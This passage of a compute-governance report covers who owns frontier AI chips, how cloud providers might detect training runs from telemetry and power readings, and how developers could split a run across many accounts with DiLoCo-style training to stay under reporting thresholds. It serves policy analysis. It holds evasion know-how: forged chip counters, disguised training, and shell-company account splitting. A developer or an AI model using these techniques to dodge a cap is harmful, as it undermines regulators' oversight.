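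Chips that any customer can rent are mostly at smaller sites, and their number can only be partly estimated. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers accounted for 65% of CoreWeave's revenue. Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. If CoreWeave's chips were divided in proportion to revenue, its other customers shared about 270,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta had a contract for some of those. Google's cloud business had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that Google used 35% of that for its own models, which leaves about 1.1 million for outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI can't identify the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Dozens of other neoclouds may own more than half of those chips, but some neoclouds rent whole sites to Microsoft.

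The open market is therefore large relative to a low cap on training compute. Any of these companies could supply the 325 or so H100s needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4's would need more than half of the capacity CoreWeave has left after its two main customers. At that scale, a few long contracts matter more than the open market.

### Where the leading developers get their chips

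The next table lists large sites that each developer uses, with estimated capacity in late 2026 where available. Developers train models and serve users at these sites, and Epoch AI's data don't separate the two uses.

| Developer | Large sites (millions of H100-equivalents) | Who owns the chips | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene (1.02); Fairwater Atlanta (0.77, shared with Microsoft) | Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave | Mostly long-term cloud contracts |
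| Anthropic | New Carlisle (0.82); Lake Mariner (0.29); Colossus 1 (0.28); part of Colossus 2 | Mainly Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, with some from CoreWeave | Cloud contracts, including the whole of Colossus 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Pryor (0.64) and many others | Google | Internal allocation |
| Meta | Prometheus (0.77) | Mostly Meta | Internal allocation, plus cloud contracts of up to six years |
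| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 (1.48, shared with Anthropic and Cursor) | SpaceXAI, with outside investors | Own site, partly rented out |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei (0.03) | Alibaba | Own site |
| ByteDance | Bayin Ulanqab (no estimate) | Possibly ByteDance; also Oracle | Own site if the attribution is right, plus cloud rental |
| Meituan | A cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, by its own account | Unknown | Unknown |
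| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, cites SpaceX's stock-market filing as its source for Anthropic's use of the Colossus sites. The filing describes cloud services agreements signed in May 2026. But Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret, even when both companies have announced that they work together.

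A contract's value, when public, gives a rough measure of the computing capacity it buys. Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. At $1.34 per H100-equivalent per hour, Epoch AI's estimate for long contracts signed at that time, this buys about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Meta also has contracts with Google ($10 billion over six years) and Nebius ($3 billion over five), and reportedly one with Oracle for $20 billion. Together the four would supply 600,000 to 680,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the Oracle contract also runs for six years. Meta had about 1.7 million of its own in operation at the end of 2025.

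Such sums are for future capacity. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 imply that Meta was then paying at most a third of the full annual rate. A regulator that relied on announced contracts would overestimate the computing power a developer could use today, but would get advance notice of what the developer could use in a year or two.

### What a duty on cloud companies would leave out

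A law that applied only to companies that rent out computing power, and only to their customers' use of it, would leave Meta free to train at any scale in its own data centers. Google and SpaceXAI would have to check how Anthropic used their chips but could exceed the limit in their own training. In June 2026, the sites that such a law would clearly cover (those with a single outside user) held 30% of the capacity at the 18 sites in the table. Shared sites held another 31%, and the law would cover part of that, because it would apply to a chip only while the owner assigned it to a customer.

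The boundary of a rental rule would be arbitrary. Such a rule would have applied to Colossus 1 only once Anthropic became its user, although SpaceXAI owned the same chips in the same building before and after.

The rule would also give Google, Meta and SpaceXAI an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which would face a limit that those three would not. A cap meant to slow the most advanced AI research would slow it at some companies and give investors a reason to move money to the others.

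Heim and colleagues' remedy is to treat a company that supplies its own computing power as a provider, which would bring all five developers under the law. It would also bring in companies that few people associate with frontier AI, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, mainly for self-driving cars. A cap on holdings set at 32,500 H100s would affect Tesla, though a cap on total FLOP might never do so.

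### The cost of moving from renting to owning

A developer could escape a rule that covers only rented chips by buying its own, but this is expensive for a single run. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's Abilene site cost $31.2 billion for 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or about $30,600 each. At that price, the 32,500 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would cost about $1 billion to buy, compared with $190 million to $250 million to rent. The buyer also pays for electricity and staff, but still has the chips when the run ends.

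Epoch AI assumes a purchase price of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion, about a third, pays for land, buildings and power supply. A developer that buys chips and rents space from a data center landlord would therefore need about $700 million for the smaller cluster.

Replacing everything that a leading developer rents would be very expensive. At $38 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion, more than four times its cloud bill for that year. OpenAI has instead committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

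Construction also takes time. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. SpaceXAI was faster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing there to the end of February 2025, and the site had about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October. SpaceXAI started with an existing building and installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly. Most developers would probably need longer, and a regulator with satellite images could watch them build. The delay gives a legislature some time to close the gap, if it is willing to amend the law.

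xAI has already made this move. It trained Grok 2 on chips that belonged to Oracle, then opened Colossus 1 in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used before SpaceX acquired it.

Anthropic may be the next to own its chips. It reportedly planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, and OpenAI is also said to be interested in owning chips. In June, Epoch AI listed a site called Fluidstack Lake Mariner, where the neocloud Fluidstack owned the chips and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 used them. By late October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* called the site Anthropic Lake Mariner and put it at 125,600 TPU v7 chips and $8.0 billion. The new name doesn't prove that Anthropic bought the chips. If Anthropic did buy them, a site nearly twice the size needed to repeat the Grok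 4 run would have left the rental market in a few months without any new construction.

### Hidden clusters and double counting

Epoch AI's site data cover 99 data centers and an estimated 46% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Coverage is improving quickly, as *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported 27% for July. The largest sites are the hardest to miss, so the list of 18 frontier-size sites is probably more complete than the data as a whole.

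Smaller sites are a problem for a cap at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI says many data centers below 100 megawatts may be missing from its data, and 32,500 H100s with their servers and networking need only about 47 megawatts. Newer chips would need less. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to measure because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no cooling fans visible from above. A regulator can use satellite images to identify who has the capacity for the very largest runs, but would still need reports from owners at the thresholds in most proposals.

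Experts also disagree about sites that everyone can see. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to reach one gigawatt first, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Anyone who adds up these figures has to avoid counting chips twice. CoreWeave rents to Microsoft, which rents to OpenAI, so one chip can appear in three companies' announcements. Epoch AI assigns each rented chip to the cloud company and counts owners and users separately, but it still has to decide some cases by convention. It counts the chips that Amazon and Google use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%. The June table also contains a simple error, a row labeled as a cooling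 test that repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site.

The ownership figures also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate held through 2026, about 70% of the capacity that exists now was added after Epoch AI's count of owners ended. The hyperscalers' share could have changed noticeably since then. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

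### Weak data on China

Even China's total AI computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Its estimate of the share located in China, based on customs data, is about twice as high.

Estimates for single sites can change a lot. In June 2026 Epoch AI put Alibaba's Zhangbei data center at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. In September Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data, listed it at 32,000, a figure that assumes the site contains 213,000 H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. On November 1 Epoch AI raised its figure for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 76,000 to 97,000, then cut it to 53,000 five days later. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner of the Bayin Ulanqab site but marks this as speculative. Tech Buzz China's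 *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as the company claims.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use computing power without a know-your-customer scheme or something similar. Such a scheme would help with the chips they rent from American providers, but not with clusters that Alibaba or Huawei runs for itself. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted depends on these numbers, unlike an American cap on American developers, because each side would have to compare the other's declared chips with an independent estimate. For China, the estimate for a single large site can change by a factor of four within three months.

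## Engineering tests of what a provider can tell about a workload

Companies that rent out AI chips have records that satellite images can't provide. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and learned that providers often record how busy the chips are, as well as billing data, to help tune their services. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) treated it as an open question whether this data can show that a customer is training a model. The most relevant experiments date from 2026.

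### Signals from outside the workload

The table shows what a provider can observe without reading a customer's code or data. A customer that leases a whole site, including the provider's chips, usually belongs in the bare-metal column. The last column covers tenants who bring their own chips and network.

| Signal | Virtual machines | Bare metal | Landlord's building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Yes | Only if the tenant declares them |
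| Hours billed | Yes | Yes | Only the length of the lease |
| Wiring between machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, at the provider's switches | No |
| Amount of data stored | Yes | If the provider supplies the storage | No |
| Chip activity counters | Yes | Only through the customer's software | No |
| Power draw | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a hall or building |

A chip reports activity counters, such as utilization, memory use and temperature, to the machine it sits in. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of that machine can reset, forge or suppress these counters. A bare-metal customer often has that control, so the provider needs to rely on signals from its own equipment.

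*LLMPrism* (2025) describes a diagnostic tool for companies that run training platforms and know only which machines each tenant rents. Chips in the same training job exchange data in a fixed pattern, so the tool can sort chips into jobs from about a minute of network traffic records. It can't link chips inside one machine this way, because their traffic never reaches the network switches. Sorting chips into jobs would let a provider add up the chip-hours of each run separately, which it would need to do to enforce a cap on total FLOP.

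Storage might help too, because a training run regularly saves large checkpoints, but none of the classification experiments below uses it.

### Classification experiments

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model computes an output. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, the chips work out how each parameter should change. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Running a finished model, known as inference, requires only forward passes. The model first reads the prompt (prefill), then generates the answer piece by piece (decoding). Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but during decoding they mostly wait for data from memory.

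These differences affect power draw, memory use and network traffic. To build a classifier, researchers record many jobs of known type, summarize short stretches of each recording as a set of numbers, and fit a program that uses those numbers to separate the types. Most of the recent studies use a random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees by vote.

Heim and colleagues drew on earlier work in which classifiers told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center. They doubted that classifiers would do as well on commercial clouds, where hardware and software vary more, and thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer.

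Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the activity counters on a much wider range of equipment. They read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs used nine Nvidia models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data center chip two generations newer than the A100, which they also tested. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognized 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. When they left one chip model out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on that model, accuracy stayed above 99%, so a provider might not need to retrain the classifier for every new generation of chips. These results depend on the counter readings being genuine.

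An external sensor avoids that assumption. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which causes a brief dip in power.

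Their inference recordings contained only prefill-style forward passes, with no decoding. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later tested two of their published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One flagged 2.4% of prefill as training and the other flagged 100%. Kimpson used a different model and slightly different equipment, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a classifier's accuracy on a new customer's work can be far from the published figure.

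A data center landlord can't attach a power probe to each chip, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on the building's supply would reveal. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. Power falls by around 30% during each exchange, so the site's total power rises and falls in a regular cycle. The method tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs, with false alarms in 1% of inference recordings. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

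All of those readings came from a simulation. Its training half rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against a real site. They also warn that servers that only run prefill, or that process large batches of stored requests, may produce a similar beat. The experiments on real hardware were small. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once and the other two studies used one, while a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 32,500.

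Several of these studies also found that a customer who disguises training can lower the detection rate, sometimes to below half, but the disguise usually makes the training considerably slower or less effective.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means for staff

Suppose a provider has 5,000 large customers and five of them are carrying out frontier training runs. A classifier that catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 50 false alarms, so only one flag in 11 is correct. In general:

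share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of customers doing what the provider is looking for, d is the share of those customers that the classifier detects, and f is the false alarm rate. If an engineer needs one day to investigate each flag, the 55 flags take 11 working weeks. At Rahman and Tajdari's false alarm rate of 3.06%, there would be about 153 false alarms, and one flag in 32 would be correct.

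This assumes one check per customer, but the published rates apply to recordings of seconds or minutes. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of five-minute recordings would raise about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by accumulating evidence over a day. In their simulation, only three of 2,000 innocent sites had set off an alarm by the end of the day. At that rate, metering each of the 5,000 customers separately would still produce seven or eight false alarms on the first day. A real customer whose normal service resembles training might set off the alarm every time, so the provider would also need to record which customers it had cleared.

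The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to check only customers with enough chips to break the limit within a year, which means about 8,000 H100s for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. If 50 of the 5,000 customers have that many, a 1% error rate produces less than one false alarm per round of checks. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the cutoff falls to about 80 H100s, and the provider would still have to check most of the 5,000.

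Many of these customers really are training models, but ones small enough for the cap to allow. Even a perfect classifier would flag them all, so the provider would still have to work out the size of each run from the number of chips and how long they ran.

The provider already knows that the largest domestic developers train frontier models. It needs to know how they divide their chip-hours among the main training run, experiments and serving users. There are few such accounts, so staff could study each one closely. The customer declarations that Heim and colleagues propose are most useful here, because they give the provider specific claims to check.

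Kimpson tested a check of this kind by recording an H200 while it did permitted work and fitting a program to flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the training he then ran, despite having seen no examples of training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the chip was idle for most of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy service. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the program flagged all prefill. A provider would therefore need to record every kind of work a developer declares, and presumably do so again when the developer changed its software. An alarm also shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training.

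### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Pre-training, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict a fixed body of text. Developers now follow it with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model must generate new attempts after each round of updates. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers generate these attempts with the same software they use to serve customers.

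Generation can take up most of the process. That survey measured it at 49% of the time per step on one workload and 58% on another with longer chains of reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation takes up to 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). *PEARL* (2026) reports 81.8% of the total time for a small model being trained to fix software, even with four times as many chips generating attempts as updating the model.

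If a developer uses 10,000 chips in that ratio, a classifier that examines each chip separately would label 2,000 as training a model and 8,000 as running one. Each label would correctly describe what its chip is doing, but all 10,000 chips are helping to produce the same new model. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for this kind of training, the generating chips can work continuously and pause only to receive new parameters. *CTRL* (2026) describes generating attempts and updating the model on the same chips at the same time, so even a single chip may not fit a single label.

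The published classifiers offer little guidance here. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning in their training samples, and the method for reading a building's power relies on the regular rhythm of conventional training. A provider might connect the two groups of chips through the regular transfers of new parameters if it supplies both, but not if the developer rents them from different companies. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the format of the numbers an unreliable sign, because developers have trained large models in the low-precision formats once associated with inference.

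A law that caps total FLOP therefore has to say whether generated attempts count. Excluding them would exempt a large and possibly growing part of the work, but including them makes the provider's estimate less certain. Decoding leaves a chip's arithmetic units partly idle, so the 58% of time spent generating may be a much smaller share of the FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that the distinction between training and inference will stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

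### Confidential computing and stronger checks

When a customer uses confidential computing, the provider can still count chips and hours and measure power use and traffic between machines, but it cannot settle a doubtful case by looking at the customer's code, data or model.

The same hardware can produce evidence of what software it has loaded. In a process called attestation, it signs a digital fingerprint of that software, which an outsider can compare with the fingerprint of a known program. A developer could use this to show that certain machines had loaded an approved program that serves users and cannot change the model. To show that it was staying within a cap, though, a developer would need certificates for all its chips, including those at other providers.

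Monfared and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Attestation shows where software came from and that it is isolated from other users, but not how much computing it does. Nvidia's system isn't meant to resist advanced physical attacks, and researchers have broken it cheaply. This is a bigger problem when a developer owns its data center, because a developer that rents can't normally touch the machines.

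Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a more ambitious check, in which chips keep logs of their activity for inspectors to analyze later. Commercial chips still had no tamper-proof log in February 2026, when Monfared and colleagues described a partial substitute. They sent chips timed puzzles, which a chip solves more slowly if it is busy with something else. The delay can reveal that a chip is in use, but not what it is being used for.

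Auditors can also repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. They have usually had to accept approximate matches, because rounding differences make the same model give slightly different numbers on different equipment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced inference results to the last bit across several Nvidia chips by imitating their rounding in software. The method requires detailed records of how the original job ran, and it doesn't work with some common software operations.

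Repeating the work also makes power readings far more informative. The energy a chip needs per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, so the same energy use can correspond to very different amounts of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading alone could miss hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because other formats run faster. Under the most favorable assumptions, which include the ability to repeat the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. But repeating the work requires the developer's model and inputs, and a leading developer is unlikely to give those to a cloud company that sells competing models.

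## Experiments in splitting a training run across sites and providers

A developer that divides a training run among several cloud providers looks like a smaller customer to each of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this compute structuring, after breaking up bank deposits to keep each below a reporting threshold. Dividing the training of a large model this way was impractical until recently because the chips had to exchange too much data. Newer training methods have removed much of that obstacle.

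Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one developer uses several clusters, from decentralized training, in which a community of contributors supplies the machines. People often confuse the two in policy debates. Distributed training is the bigger problem for a cap that relies on cloud companies, because a developer with a large budget can rent the clusters through ordinary contracts.

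### Why the chips usually sit together

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. The groups must average their gradients and all make the same change before any of them can start the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips may have to update each other several times a second.

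A gradient has one number for each parameter, so every exchange of gradients is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a 671-billion-parameter model over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and training would take 5,000 years. Data centers avoid this with links thousands of times faster, but Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will limit even ordinary training runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

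### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best-known way around this. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
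3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ_old.
4. The sites average these differences to get a single update, Δ.
5. A program called the outer optimizer uses Δ to change θ_old, and every site begins the next round from the result.

For M sites, the simplest version is:

Δ = [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)] / M

θ_new = θ_old − η × Δ

Here η sets the size of the change. If η is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues found that this averaging performed poorly. They got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the earlier rounds' updates to the current one, so that changes that recur over several rounds build up.

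Exchanging data every H steps instead of every step divides the traffic by H. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut traffic further by rounding each number in the update to 4 bits. They also sent the update in pieces while training continued, which spread out the traffic and reduced waiting.

The table compares these methods for a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each training step takes 26 seconds, the time assumed for that model in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The numbers are 16 bits long except in the last row.

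| Method | Size of each update | Time between exchanges | Average sending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 810 gigabytes | 26 seconds | 250 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 810 gigabytes | 43 minutes | 2.5 gigabits per second |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4-bit updates | 203 gigabytes | 43 minutes | 0.6 gigabits per second |

These rates are minimums because they assume sending can take up the whole interval. If the sites stop training during each exchange, they need faster links to avoid long waits. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, Charles and colleagues estimate that ordinary training needs 324 gigabits per second and DiLoCo with H = 100 needs 34.

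### Results from 150 million to 72 billion parameters

The largest run in the table below is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained over ordinary internet connections. The FLOP totals use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per training token.

| Run | Parameters | Groups of chips | Reduction in data sent | Quality compared with ordinary training | Total FLOP |
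|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500-fold | Slightly better | 2 × 10^20 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 400-fold | Equal | 2 × 10^21 |
| DiLoCo scaling laws, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | At least 30-fold | Loss 0.3% higher | 1 × 10^22 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 8 | Over 100-fold | 0.3 points lower on text tests | 3 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | About 400-fold | No matched comparison | 6 × 10^22 |
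| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | – | – | No matched comparison | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | About 4,400-fold | No matched comparison | 5 × 10^23 |

DiLoCo's good result in 2023 depends on what it is compared with. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo scored 15.02, while ordinary training with the same amount of text and computing scored 15.30. But one group of chips reached 14.72 by making eight times as many updates, which took eight times as long. Increasing DiLoCo from 8 groups to 64 used eight times as much computing but improved its score only to 14.96.

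Charles and colleagues measured how this penalty changes with model size. With eight groups, the loss (another measure of prediction error) was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Even the 1.1% difference would take about 25% more computing to make up, by their formula for ordinary training.

The penalty may not disappear in larger models. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate formula for four groups, which implies that the penalty should vanish at about 4 billion parameters. But when they trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters using four groups, the loss was still about 0.3% higher than in ordinary training. With two groups, the larger models did slightly better than ordinary training.

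INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect, showed that the method works between distant machines connected over the internet. Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each trained for 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger, needed only 70 seconds to exchange updates for every 20 minutes of training. Each participant sent fewer than 2% of the numbers in its update, rounded to 2 bits, and saved what it had left out for later rounds. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join for a reward, and at least 70 participants joined over the course of the run.

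The quality of these internet runs varies widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on almost twice as much text in a conventional cluster, scored 65.6%. Nous Research's Consilience, trained on the company's Psyche network, scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing. LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7% with less than a third of Consilience's training compute. Data and training choices also affect these scores, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting the run.

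Reinforcement learning is easier to split, because the machines that generate attempts can work with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and the generating machines did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a training run, a developer can place more of the run with other providers without losing much efficiency. However, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

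### Splits between large data centers

Google's latest method no longer makes the groups wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that combines updates from whichever groups have sent them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and then sends out new parameters. A group that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a run split into eight groups kept 88% of its capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that dropped the failed machines and continued.

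The purpose was to cope with broken hardware, but a provider that closes an account removes a group of chips in much the same way. If a run uses 43 equal blocks, each from a different provider, and one provider cuts off the developer, the developer loses about 2% of its chips and can keep training. Kryś and colleagues warn that split training makes runs harder to shut down as well as to detect. To stop such a run, a government would need to reach most of the providers at about the same time.

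*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also tried the method between real data centers, training a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Google also combined two generations of its chips in one run without losing quality.

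Companies that can pay for dedicated fiber can split even the largest runs without DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* plans a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP over 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of cable. The sites would average their gradients after every step, as in ordinary training, and a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Google had already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighboring data center buildings, and Nvidia had tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart.

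Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer one large campus as long as they can get enough power for it. More sites mean more permits, more points of failure and harder engineering. The companies best able to split a frontier run therefore have little reason to do it now, except to get enough power. A cap that each provider applied separately would give them another reason.

### How far internet runs are from the frontier

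Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total of about 5 × 10^26. That is about 1/200 of a 10^26 FLOP cap and about half of the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The run typically combined around 17 groups of at least eight chips, which a single neocloud could supply as a small order.

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the computing used in internet-wide training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet-wide runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The newest evidence suggests slower growth, because Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing as Consilience.

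Epoch AI doubts that decentralized networks can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, had enough capacity at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have spent about $30 billion on equipment, enough to buy AI chips for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

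Even the lower figure matters for a strict cap, because a network 30 times larger could easily pass 10^24 FLOP and might reach 10^25, perhaps without a rental contract large enough for any provider to notice. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on large data centers, regulators cannot control models small enough for decentralized projects to train.

### Splitting a run of 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. If providers had to report any customer with more than about 760 H100s (an aggregate TPP of about 12 million), the developer would have to split the run across some 43 accounts to avoid being reported. It could open each account with a different provider or hold several at the same provider under different names, which would probably require shell companies or false identities.

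Training would also become less efficient. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that eight groups need about 1.5 times as much computing as one to produce an equally good model, and that 10,000 groups would need about 6 times as much. A simple curve through those figures is:

extra computing factor = M^0.195

With 43 groups, the factor is about 2.1. The developer could use the same number of chips for about six months instead of three, or keep to 90 days and accept a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how the threshold changes the calculation, with costs based on the same rental prices as before.

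| Largest unreported account | Accounts needed | Extra computing factor | Time to match a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 90 days | $190–250 million |
| 8,000 H100s | About 4 | 1.3 | 118 days | $250–330 million |
| 760 H100s | 43 | 2.1 | 187 days | $400–520 million |
| 80 H100s | About 400 | 3.2 | 290 days | $610–810 million |

To finish in 90 days, the developer would need more accounts, and each added account would make the run less efficient. Allowing for that loss, it would need about 106 accounts with 760 chips each, or about 80,000 H100s in total.

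These figures are rough, because Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight groups. Their formula for any number of groups gives a factor of 2.4 for 43 groups, but their results for larger models suggest a smaller factor. The table also assumes that every account provides a block of well-connected chips and that the blocks can exchange updates fast enough.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models a developer that keeps every site below 16 H100s, the size at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a declaration. The developer buys its chips, connects the sites over ordinary internet lines and trains for up to two years. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

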